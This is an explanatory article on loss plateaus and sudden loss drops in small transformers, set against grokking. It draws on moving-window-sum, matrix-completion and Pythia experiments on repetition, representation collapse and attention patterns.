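# Loss plateaus and sudden drops in transformer training, compared with grokking

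## Two ways a model can stall before it suddenly improves

A loss plateau is a long stretch of training in which a model's error barely falls. Some plateaus end abruptly, and most of the improvement then happens in a small part of the training run. Researchers often see this in transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, especially in small transformers trained on mathematical tasks such as modular arithmetic.

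Abrupt learning and grokking both involve a long wait followed by a sudden improvement. In abrupt learning, the model does badly on both its training examples and new examples, then improves on both at once. In grokking, the model solves its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later, sometimes after about a thousand times as much training.

### What the curves measure

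A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or symbols such as the number 14) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely. Each adjustment is called a step and uses a batch of examples. Arithmetic fits this format because the answer is the token that follows "a b =".

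Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a set of examples is the average over them. In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round to 0 on reaching 113, so there are 113 possible answers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer trained on this task. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, and 0.01 if it gives a probability of 0.99. The loss has no upper limit, and a confidently wrong model can have a higher loss than one that guesses uniformly. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million has a loss of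 13.8, almost three times that of the uniform guess.

Accuracy, the share of predictions in which the correct token has the highest probability, is a cruder measure than loss. Once the correct answer ranks first on every example, accuracy stays at 100% even if the loss keeps falling. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a modular-arithmetic run in which training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The training loss then fell from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 while accuracy on unseen examples climbed towards 99%. That drop in loss corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct answer from 99.8% to 99.98%.

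Researchers hold some examples out of training and compute the loss and accuracy on them to find out whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples. These held-out examples are called test data, or validation data in many papers. The train-test gap is the difference between the model's performance on the training examples and on the held-out ones.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in a sequence. Each position holds a vector, a list of numbers. To update the vector at position i, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then applies a linear transformation to the vectors and averages them using those weights. The weights A_ij, which measure how much position i draws on position j, form the attention pattern. Some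 experiments use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The weights can then be negative and need not sum to one, so the result is a weighted sum instead of an average.

The other is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, regardless of the examples in the batch. With a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each weight loses 0.1% of its value per step. A weight that doesn't help lower the loss would shrink by half in roughly 700 steps, while the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight, keeps rebuilding the useful ones.

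### Fresh examples and repeated examples

In online training, every step uses a batch of newly sampled examples, whereas training on a fixed dataset cycles through a limited set of examples many times. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared the two in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* by training one network on 50,000 synthetic images for 100 epochs and another on 5 million in a single pass. Both networks process the same number of images in the same number of steps, but only the first can benefit from memorising particular images.

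In online training, the training loss and the test loss are in effect the same, because the model computes its loss on each batch of new sequences before the optimiser uses that batch to update the weights. The training loss therefore estimates the loss on new data, up to sampling noise, and it stays high if the model cannot do the task. With a fixed dataset, the two losses can differ, because a model with enough weights can memorise the answers to its training examples without finding the rule that generates them.

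### Abrupt learning: both losses fall together

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied abrupt learning in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The input is a sequence of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, and the output is the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input that begins 5, 14, 9 has an output that begins 5, 2, 6. Each training step used 256 new sequences. There are 16^16 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so the model practically never receives the same one twice.

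The loss soon settles at a high value, stays there, and then falls quickly to the lowest value possible. In Gopalani and Hu's main run, it barely moves between steps 50 and 150. The lowest possible loss is above zero because they computed it over the whole sequence, including the random inputs, which no model can predict better than chance. Accuracy, which they measured only on the outputs, jumps as the loss drops. The attention pattern has no readable structure before the drop, but afterwards each output position attends to the one or two inputs that determine the correct output.

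Gopalani and Hu used linear attention because earlier work had attributed long plateaus to the softmax, and they found similar curves when they put the softmax back. The effect also occurs on tasks other than sums. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (*Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, 2024) saw a sudden drop in loss when they trained a transformer to fill in the missing entries of matrices, again with 256 matrices per step.

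### Grokking: the training examples come first

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the other phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings, to fill in the tables of mathematical operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. Each number was an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained on a random portion of each table and tested on the rest.

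In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a model on division modulo 97, using half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, or 4,656 examples. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to match training accuracy. At their usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training examples.

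The test loss in this run has no plateau. It rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then falls. The flat curve in the well-known plot shows test accuracy. Test loss can rise while accuracy stays flat because, as the model becomes more confident in its answers, each wrong answer on an unseen equation adds more to the loss.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues measured it for the composition of permutations of five objects. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets the two times moved closer together, so grokking is most pronounced when there is barely enough data to generalise. For another operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the model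 memorised its training examples but did not generalise within the step budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the model needed, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. They usually applied it, but left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. The model still generalised in that run.

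*ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, describes the same order of events as a feature of networks trained on finite datasets and reports that researchers have since found it in a range of structured and algorithmic settings. The table compares the two kinds of stall.

| Kind of stall | Training loss | Test loss | What the model still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning | High and nearly flat, then falls suddenly | The same curve as the training loss | A way to do the hard part of the task on any example, old or new |
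| Grokking | Falls early to near zero, then creeps lower | High, and may rise for a long time before it falls | A rule that also works on examples outside the training set |

### Why people confuse the two

Sudden loss drops and grokking are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both phase transitions. They also use the term for other sudden changes during training, such as the formation of induction heads (attention heads that copy from earlier text). Gopalani and Hu cite the grokking study by Nanda and colleagues among their opening examples of abrupt learning, and only later distinguish the two, calling grokking "a fixed-dataset phenomenon". The plots also look alike, because in both cases accuracy on new data stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. That curve alone doesn't show whether the model has already solved its training examples.

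*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* shows how easily the two run together.

That paper, from 2022, trained small transformers on linear regression problems and found sudden drops in the training loss, which it calls phase transitions and describes as "reminiscent" of grokking. Because these drops occur in the training loss itself, they fit the description of abrupt learning. When the same appendix limits the training data to 8,192 problems and tunes the learning rate and batch size, the test loss first rises steeply and later drops to nearly the target value. Only this experiment resembles the run of Power and colleagues. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats grokking as the closest small-scale analogue of the abrupt changes it finds when word fragments in a model's output begin to form coherent words.

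A grokking run also contains a short period that looks like a loss plateau. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, divide grokking into three phases, and in the first the model does badly on both training and test data. This phase was brief in their example, addition modulo 97 with half the data. The model had fitted its training examples before step 300, and test accuracy caught up at about step 7,000. They identify grokking by the delay between those two points, although for simplicity they also apply the word to every run that eventually generalises.

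*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction. A run shows grokking when near-perfect test accuracy comes much later than near-perfect training accuracy, and if the two improve together, the run is "not the same phenomenon". However, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the definition is not strict, and that researchers tend to consider a run more typical of grokking when its training performance is near perfect than when it is stuck at a middling level. They add that the jump often looks less remarkable on a plot of loss than on a plot of accuracy.

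In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied networks simpler than transformers, with no nonlinear functions between the layers. They deliberately started the networks in a state that captured only one of the two patterns in the data. From a random start, the network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. From the trapped state it took about 5,500, and then improved abruptly. With 512 training samples there was no large train-test gap, so this stall resembles abrupt learning even though the dataset was fixed. With only 25 samples a gap did open, but the training error was also stuck on a plateau, and both errors fell when the network escaped after about 1,500 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner call this grokking and argue that it does not require memorisation. Under the stricter definition, the 25-sample run mixes the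 two kinds of stall, because the gap opened while the training set was still unsolved. Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that the label "grokking" covers several distinct mechanisms with only "a superficial resemblance".

Power and colleagues had made a similar distinction in their original report. They noted that a 2015 study of an algorithmic task contained a "grok-like" learning curve, but said that it reflected a difficulty in optimisation, whereas their own result concerned generalisation.

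## What the model has learned while the loss is flat

During a loss plateau, a transformer often learns the easy part of its task and gives repetitive answers to the rest. Gopalani and Hu found both effects in their moving-window-sum experiment. They also found that the model's internal vectors at different positions come to point in almost the same direction.

### The moving-window sum

The task is to copy the first of 16 random numbers and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. A separator token marks the end of the inputs. If the inputs begin 3, 9, 12, 5, the outputs begin 3, 12, 4, 0. The third output is 4 because 9 + 12 = 21, and 21 modulo 17 is 4.

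After the model's single attention head, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and an output layer scores each of the 18 possible tokens (the numbers 0 to 16 and the separator). To solve the task, the head has to fetch the right inputs for every output, and the feed-forward network has to add them modulo 17. Gopalani and Hu used a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have caused the plateau.

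### The easy part comes first

During the plateau, the model learns a partial solution. It learns to produce the first output while its accuracy on the other 15 is still poor. The first output is easier because it only requires copying one number.

This progress barely lowers the loss, which is an average over 32 predictions: the 15 inputs after the first, the separator and the 16 outputs. The inputs are random, so predicting each one gives an expected loss of at least ln 16, about 2.77, and those 15 predictions keep the average at about 1.3 or higher. Guessing evenly among the 16 possible values of the first output also gives a loss of 2.77, so learning to copy it lowers the average by only 0.09. The remaining 15 outputs contribute about another 1.3, which the model can remove only by learning to add the right pairs.

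Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions in other tasks too. In one, a model adds two numbers of up to four digits and writes the answer backwards, so for 5,824 + 7,659 = 13,483 it should write 3, 8, 4, 3, 1. During the plateau, the model learns to predict the final digit, which is the carry from the thousands column, before it can do the rest of the sum. The carry can only be 0 or 1, whereas the other digits have ten possible values. In the prefix-sum task, where each output is the running total of the inputs, the partial solution is again the first output, which equals the first input.

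In a permutation task, the model receives 16 numbers and a new order for them, and has to write the numbers in that order. During the plateau, it has learned which numbers belong in the answer but not how to use the instructions about where they go, so it writes the right numbers in the wrong order.

The idea of a partial solution fits some tasks less well. In the histogram task, each output is the number of times the corresponding input occurs in the list, and Gopalani and Hu count nearly 100% repetition in the output as the partial solution. With 16 inputs drawn from 12 values, a model that answers "2" everywhere is right about 37% of the time, so a constant answer is a reasonable guess, but it involves no counting. When the task was to copy or reverse the input, the plateau was too short to identify a partial solution.

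Transformers also learn simple statistical tasks in stages. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on sequences in which each token depends on the few tokens before it. It describes intermediate models whose predictions approximate those of a simpler rule that uses fewer preceding tokens.

### Repeated outputs and nearly parallel vectors

Gopalani and Hu measured repetition bias using repetition frequency. For outputs y₁ to yₙ, this is the number of neighbouring pairs with yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁, divided by n − 1. The sequence 7, 7, 7, 2 has two matching pairs out of three, so its repetition frequency is 0.67.

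In the moving-window-sum run, this frequency is low before training and rises to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps, when 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in a typical output sequence match. In the correct answers, only about 6% of neighbouring pairs match on average. Two neighbouring sums share one input, so they are equal only when their other two inputs are equal, which happens once in 16 cases, and the first output never equals the second.

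Inside the model, the vectors that the final layer produces at different output positions come to point in nearly the same direction, which is called representation collapse. Gopalani and Hu measured this by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Excluding the first output, which the model already gets right, the average rises to about 0.95 early in training, equivalent to an angle of about 18 degrees.

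When the vectors at different positions are nearly parallel, the model usually outputs the same token at each of them. This happens because a normalisation step rescales each vector before the output layer, so two vectors that differ only in length produce identical token scores, and nearly parallel vectors produce nearly identical ones.

The collapse happens in the attention layer. The vectors at different positions are not nearly parallel when they enter the layer, but during training the cosine similarity of its outputs quickly approaches 1 and their length grows rapidly. Gopalani and Hu also trained models with two, four and six layers, in which the collapse was milder in the early layers and almost complete in the last. The effect persisted when they used several attention heads, put the softmax back or replaced the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent. Earlier researchers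 had described a similar collapse in deep transformers with softmax attention, but it occurs before training starts, whereas in these shallow models it appears only after a few steps of training.

Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss is still nearly flat, the repetition and the collapse both decrease, and the attention head gradually puts more of its weight on the correct inputs. This improvement in attention seems to end the plateau, since Gopalani and Hu could lengthen or shorten the plateau by changing the attention pattern during training.

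### Where the repetition comes from

One possible explanation is that the model picks up the few repeats in its training data and exaggerates them. Gopalani and Hu tested this with the prefix-sum task, in which neighbouring outputs are never equal. For the inputs 3, 9, 12, 5, the running totals modulo 17 are 3, 12, 7, 12. Neighbouring totals differ because each step adds a number from 1 to 16, which always changes the total modulo 17.

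On this task, the frequency of neighbouring repeats never rose much during training, but the outputs were still repetitive because the model reused only a few tokens at scattered positions. Gopalani and Hu measured this repetition with the entropy of the tokens in each output sequence, Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the sequence made up of token i. A sequence of 16 different tokens has an entropy of 2.77, one split evenly between two tokens has 0.69, and one that repeats a single token has 0. Early in training, the entropy of the model's outputs fell well below that of the correct answers, and the average cosine similarity reached 0.8.

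This result only partly rules out the training data as the cause of the bias. A model can use few tokens even when its examples contain no neighbouring repeats, so the bias does not depend on seeing them. But neighbouring repeats almost disappeared from the model's output when the data had none, so the data do seem to affect the form the bias takes.

Gopalani and Hu also trained a model to repeat the first input at every output position. The loss on this task had no noticeable plateau, although accuracy stayed flat for a short time. A single training step raised the average cosine similarity to about 0.5. Early in training, more than 90% of the output tokens matched the first output token, even when that token was wrong. So the model learns to repeat before it learns which number to repeat. Variants of the task in which the answer changes once or three times along the sequence also had no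 loss plateau.

From this, Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive sequences are easier for a transformer to learn, and that this likely explains the bias. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it shows that a model quickly learns to repeat when repetition is correct, but not why it would repeat when repetition is mostly wrong. They leave the question of why the degeneracy arises to future work.

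In the moving-window sum, every output after the first has the same, almost even distribution over the 17 possible values. A model that cannot yet find the relevant inputs therefore gets the lowest loss by predicting nearly the same probabilities at every position. Gopalani and Hu generated outputs by always choosing the most probable token, so even a slight preference for one token could produce a long run of it. This may explain much of the repetition, but not why the vectors inside the model become so nearly parallel.

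Repetition bias is the model's tendency to produce repetitive outputs. It is separate from the amount of repetition in the training data, which can affect how long a plateau lasts.

### Repetition and collapse in language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of language models whose developers, EleutherAI and AI2, published copies saved at many points in training. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 ARC-Easy science questions, then compared the vectors the model computed for those tokens.

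In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers consisted of one token repeated, such as a line break. The similarity also rose when the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rise does not depend on always choosing the most probable token. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600. The earliest published copy of that model is from step 150, so these figures show the end of the collapse but not its start.

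In these checks, Gopalani and Hu found that representation collapse occurs in larger models trained on ordinary text. They measured the vectors and outputs at different points in training but did not relate them to a stall in the loss, so the checks do not show that those models go through a loss plateau or that repetition causes one. Gopalani and Hu also did not change the models' training to see whether less collapse would lead to faster learning.

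*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that collapse can occur while the loss is falling. In models from the same two families, Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the last-token vectors across many texts, which is roughly the number of directions the vectors substantially use. Early in training, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value, the vectors collapsed onto a few dominant directions and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Their measure also compares vectors from different texts, whereas Gopalani and Hu compared positions within a single answer.

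In models trained on ordinary text, early repetition may also arise because some words are far more common than others, an explanation that hardly applies to the moving-window sum. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that early in training, the predictions of four language models approached the overall frequencies of the tokens, regardless of context. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that after 100 steps, 99.8% of the models' output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". A model that has learned little more than which words are common will repeat those words, whether or not its loss is flat.

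A smooth loss curve can hide plateaus in the loss of individual tokens because it is an average over many tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that the loss on most tokens started at nearly the same high value and then dropped at different times.

### Copying before completing a matrix

*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* described a partial solution in detail before the moving-window-sum experiment. The researchers trained BERT, a type of transformer in which each position can attend to the whole input, to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices. They hid each entry with a probability of 30%. The matrices had rank 2, so all seven rows were combinations of the same two rows, and the visible entries gave information about the hidden ones. The model had four layers with eight attention heads each, and the loss was the mean squared error over all 49 entries.

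The loss dropped suddenly at around step 15,000. At step 4,000, well inside the plateau, the model copied the visible entries almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00034. For the hidden entries it predicted numbers close to 0, with an error of 0.2236. A model that ignored the visible entries and always guessed 0 would have an expected squared error of about 0.222 on the hidden ones, because each matrix entry is the sum of two products of random numbers between −1 and 1, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/9.

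To check that the model was only copying, the researchers replaced the symbol for a hidden entry with the token for a number such as 0.44. The model then output approximately 0.44. It did the same on random matrices with no low-rank structure. Its attention heads contributed almost nothing at this stage. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all positions, the error on hidden entries stayed at 0.2236. The same change raised the fully trained model's error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, close to the plateau value.

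Before the drop, the vectors that represent numbers were already arranged by sign and size, close to their final layout. The vectors that represent positions in the matrix began to group by column only after the drop, from about step 20,000. This order makes sense because the model needs to represent a number's value to copy it, but to work out a missing number it also needs to know which entries share a row or column.

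The researchers then retrained one part of the model at a time from random weights, holding the others at their final values. The number vectors and the feed-forward networks learned without a plateau. For the attention layers and the position vectors, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The drop for the position vectors came just before step 40,000, much later than in ordinary training.

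Which part of the task is easy depends on the model. The researchers also trained a small GPT-style transformer, which reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the full one token by token. Its loss dropped suddenly when it learned to copy the visible entries, and it never filled in the hidden ones as accurately as BERT did. Copying is a partial solution for BERT, which can do it without attention because each visible entry is already at the position where the model has to output it. The GPT-style model has to fetch the entry from earlier in the sequence, which takes attention, so copying is the hard step.

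### Features that form before the loss moves

A model can also make progress during the plateau that doesn't show in its outputs. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, and exploring a graph. The models saw each training example at most once, so their training and test performance both started out poor, unlike in grokking.

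Naidu and colleagues saw the clearest sudden drops when they compared separate training runs that used progressively more computation. In six of the ten tasks, the best loss they could reach changed little up to a certain amount of computation and then fell rapidly. Before the rapid fall, the loss was roughly constant for addition but declined gradually for multiplication. They saw similar transitions during individual runs. The effect also depended on task difficulty, and it was absent when the model had to find the largest sum in a list of only eight numbers.

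To test what the models had learned before the drop, Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's internal vectors. They looked for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry bit in addition or, in graph exploration, the queue of points found but not yet explored. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the model had not seen and compared it with a probe on a model with random weights.

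The probes found several of these intermediate results while the loss was still high. Naidu and colleagues call them "quiet features", and call those that appear as the loss falls "loud features". In addition and multiplication, the features for early output positions formed first. The carry here is an intermediate result inside the model, and learning it may not lower the loss at all. In Gopalani and Hu's addition task, by contrast, the final carry is an output token, and predicting it correctly slightly improves the model's score.

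Binary addition shows how a model can learn while its loss stays flat. Each output bit depends on the two input bits in its column and the carry from the previous column, and it is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. If the model uses the carry and only one of the input bits, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss stays at ln 2, about 0.69. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss plateaus because learning some of the parts does little to reduce it until the model has learned them all.

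They then tested whether the models use these features. For each feature, they made the smallest change to the internal vectors that stopped the probe from predicting the feature's value, and measured how much the loss rose. As a control, they did the same with random directions. The table gives the test loss in six of these experiments.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss with nothing removed | Loss with the feature removed | Loss with a random direction removed |
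|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.00000000015 | 0.789 | 0.000035 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0122 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.0143 | 0.0063 |
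| Graph exploration, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

Removing the carry increased the loss in 16-bit addition by a factor of about 40 million, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication but severely damaged 32-bit addition. For the largest-sum task, the effect was modest, with the loss rising to about three times its original value.

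The addition models in this test had already solved the task, as their tiny starting losses show. The test therefore shows that the finished models rely on the carry, but not that learning the carry during the plateau triggers the drop. Many of the quiet features also become harder to read with probes after the drop. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may switch to a different representation at that point, but they did not investigate this.

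## Experiments that change attention and shorten the plateau

Gopalani and Hu changed the attention pattern during training to test whether the plateau in the moving-window sum lasts as long as the attention head takes to find the right inputs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran related experiments on language models and two synthetic tasks in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In both studies, models given the right attention pattern improved much sooner.

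### Measuring progress in attention

Gopalani and Hu followed the head with an attention progress measure, which is the share of its attention weight that falls on the correct positions:

APM = Σ |A_ij| over the correct pairs (i, j) ÷ Σ |A_ij| over all pairs (i, j)

The formula takes the absolute values of the attention weights A_ij because some are negative in linear attention. With 16 outputs there are 31 correct pairs, one for the first output and two for each of the others. A head that spread its weight evenly over all available positions would score below 0.1, and a head that used only the correct inputs would score 1.

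During training, the measure rises from near 0 to near 0.8. The rise begins during the plateau and is more gradual than the changes in loss and accuracy. This timing fits the idea that learning the attention pattern ends the plateau, but doesn't prove it, because some other change in the network could cause both.

A researcher has to know which positions are correct to compute the measure. Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Emergence of Sparse Attention* that such measures are typically available only after a capability has appeared. They are therefore better for explaining a sudden drop than for predicting one.

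### Strengthening and weakening the correct weights

Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant from a chosen training step onwards, for every output except the first. If a head has a progress measure of 0.08, a constant of 10 raises it to about 0.47, and a constant of 0.2 lowers it to about 0.02.

When the correct attention weights were multiplied by 10 from the start, the model converged faster and repeated itself less. The average cosine similarity between its internal vectors peaked at about 0.6, compared with 0.95 in normal training, and stayed near its peak only briefly. Gopalani and Hu also made the same change at step 25, 50 or 75. The similarity dropped immediately, and then the repetition fell and the model reached the solution. An ordinary run is already highly repetitive by step 50, so strengthening the correct weights can reverse the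 collapse of the internal vectors as well as prevent it.

Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 instead made the model take much longer to converge and kept its internal vectors nearly parallel for much longer. Its outputs remained repetitive throughout the plateau.

With linear attention, a factor of 10 also makes the head's output larger and increases the gradient through the correct entries. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from a larger signal at those positions, which would help the model learn faster regardless of the rest of the attention pattern.

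### Starting with trained attention

Another experiment avoids this problem by not changing the size of the weights. Gopalani and Hu froze parts of a fully trained model and retrained the rest from random weights. In an attention head, the key and query weights determine the attention pattern, while the value and output weights determine what information the head passes on. The key and query weights act on the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and its position, so Gopalani and Hu froze the trained embeddings together with the key and query weights.

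With the trained pattern in place, the remaining layers learned the task much faster and without a significant plateau. Freezing the trained value and output weights as well made learning slightly faster still. When Gopalani and Hu instead froze the trained feed-forward network, or the trained embeddings without the keys and queries, the plateau remained, so the benefit came from the attention pattern.

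| Change to training | Loss plateau | Repetition | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Rises to about 0.8 | Peaks at about 0.95 |
| Correct attention weights × 10 from the start | Shorter | Lower | Peaks at about 0.6, very briefly |
| Correct attention weights × 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Much longer | High throughout the plateau | Stays high for much longer |
| Trained embeddings, keys and queries | Not significant | Not significant | Reaches about 0.45 |
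| Trained embeddings, keys, queries, values and output weights | Not significant | Not significant | Reaches about 0.15 |
| Trained feed-forward network, or trained embeddings | Significant | Strong | Collapse still occurs |

This agrees with the matrix-completion experiment, in which BERT's attention layers went through a plateau when retrained alone and its feed-forward networks did not.

### When a capability appears in a language model

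Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used patterns that the models learned later in training. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size, each with a different seed for its random starting weights. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, including one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

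The test for each capability was a single prompt. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number. A model counts as having the capability if, at the end of training, it assigns the missing number the highest probability as the next token.

For each successful run, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first checkpoint that gave the right answer. Binary search tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. This takes about eight checks instead of 154, but it works only if a model that has learned the answer doesn't lose it again, which they report was the case. They estimated when the change happened as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so for most of training the estimate can be off by up to 500 steps.

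Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had already reported that models of the same size can fall into separate groups, with some seeds doing well on a task and others badly. Their experiments included further training Qwen2.5 language models on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per mixture. They suggest that capabilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the training data influence the outcome. Baherwani and colleagues add that the seed affects when a capability appears.

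*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's own summary of the research, reports that in one 410-million-weight model the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6 in a short interval. Because probability is a continuous measure, the jump was not created by pass-or-fail scoring. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they locate the jump only to within about 0.7% of the run and cannot show how steep it was inside that window.

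Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification, in which the model has to choose the right one of two names. Even fairly small models learned early in training to complete the repeated word. In most runs, models with around 124 million weights could not choose the right name.

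### Moving later attention patterns into an earlier model

To test whether attention caused these jumps, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a task with the one before it. They ran the same prompt through both models, replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with that head's pattern from the later model, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. The head still used the earlier model's value vectors, so the replacement changed only which positions it attended to.

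Baherwani and colleagues repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by effect. Many of the highest-ranked heads at early checkpoints were attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token whatever the prompt contains. They discarded any head whose weight on the first token had increased at every position, and kept the top 16 of the rest.

Replacing the patterns of these heads in the earlier model closed the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing more of them gave a larger gain. In the copying task, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to easily interpreted patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the number to copy. According to Baherwani's summary, replacing the patterns of these two heads alone recovered most of the improvement. In indirect object identification, one head put much of its weight on "John" before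 the jump and moved most of it to the correct name, "Mary", afterwards.

A model can start solving different prompts for the same task at different training steps, so Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the same heads were responsible. In seven runs of the 410-million-weight model, they compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts. On average, two prompts' sets shared 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs, so the evidence for a shared copying mechanism is much stronger in some runs than in others.

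This experiment is weaker evidence than Gopalani and Hu's. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads because they raised the probability of the correct token on that prompt, so combining them was likely to give some gain. They also don't report a matching test with the later model's feed-forward layers, so the experiment doesn't establish that attention was the only change that mattered.

The two checkpoints are also at most 1,000 steps apart, so the rest of the model may already have been able to use the correct pattern at the earlier one. The test therefore shows what was missing just before the jump. Patching the correct pattern into a checkpoint from 50,000 steps earlier might have had much less effect. Baherwani's summary calls the Pythia findings "purely observational" because the researchers did not control how the models trained.

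### A task with a known attention pattern

For a controlled test, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a task they call a linear map. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and the output is another row of 16. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit. These stay the same throughout a training run, so the correct attention pattern does too.

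A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task one output bit at a time, with a drop in the loss for each bit and long plateaus between drops. Each newly learned bit lowers the average loss over the 32 tokens by only about 0.02, so the total loss looks like a staircase even though the loss on each bit falls abruptly to zero. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two heads changed from almost uniform to the correct pattern for a single output. Models with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

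Baherwani and colleagues then biased every head towards the correct inputs by adding a constant c to the attention scores at those positions before the softmax. This multiplies the weight on those positions by e^c relative to the others. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task almost immediately.

Adding the bias also worked on a harder version in which each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs. With the bias, the model converged in under 1,000 steps, whereas without it the model made almost no progress in 10,000. The model had therefore been held back by failing to find the right eight inputs, not by computing their parity.

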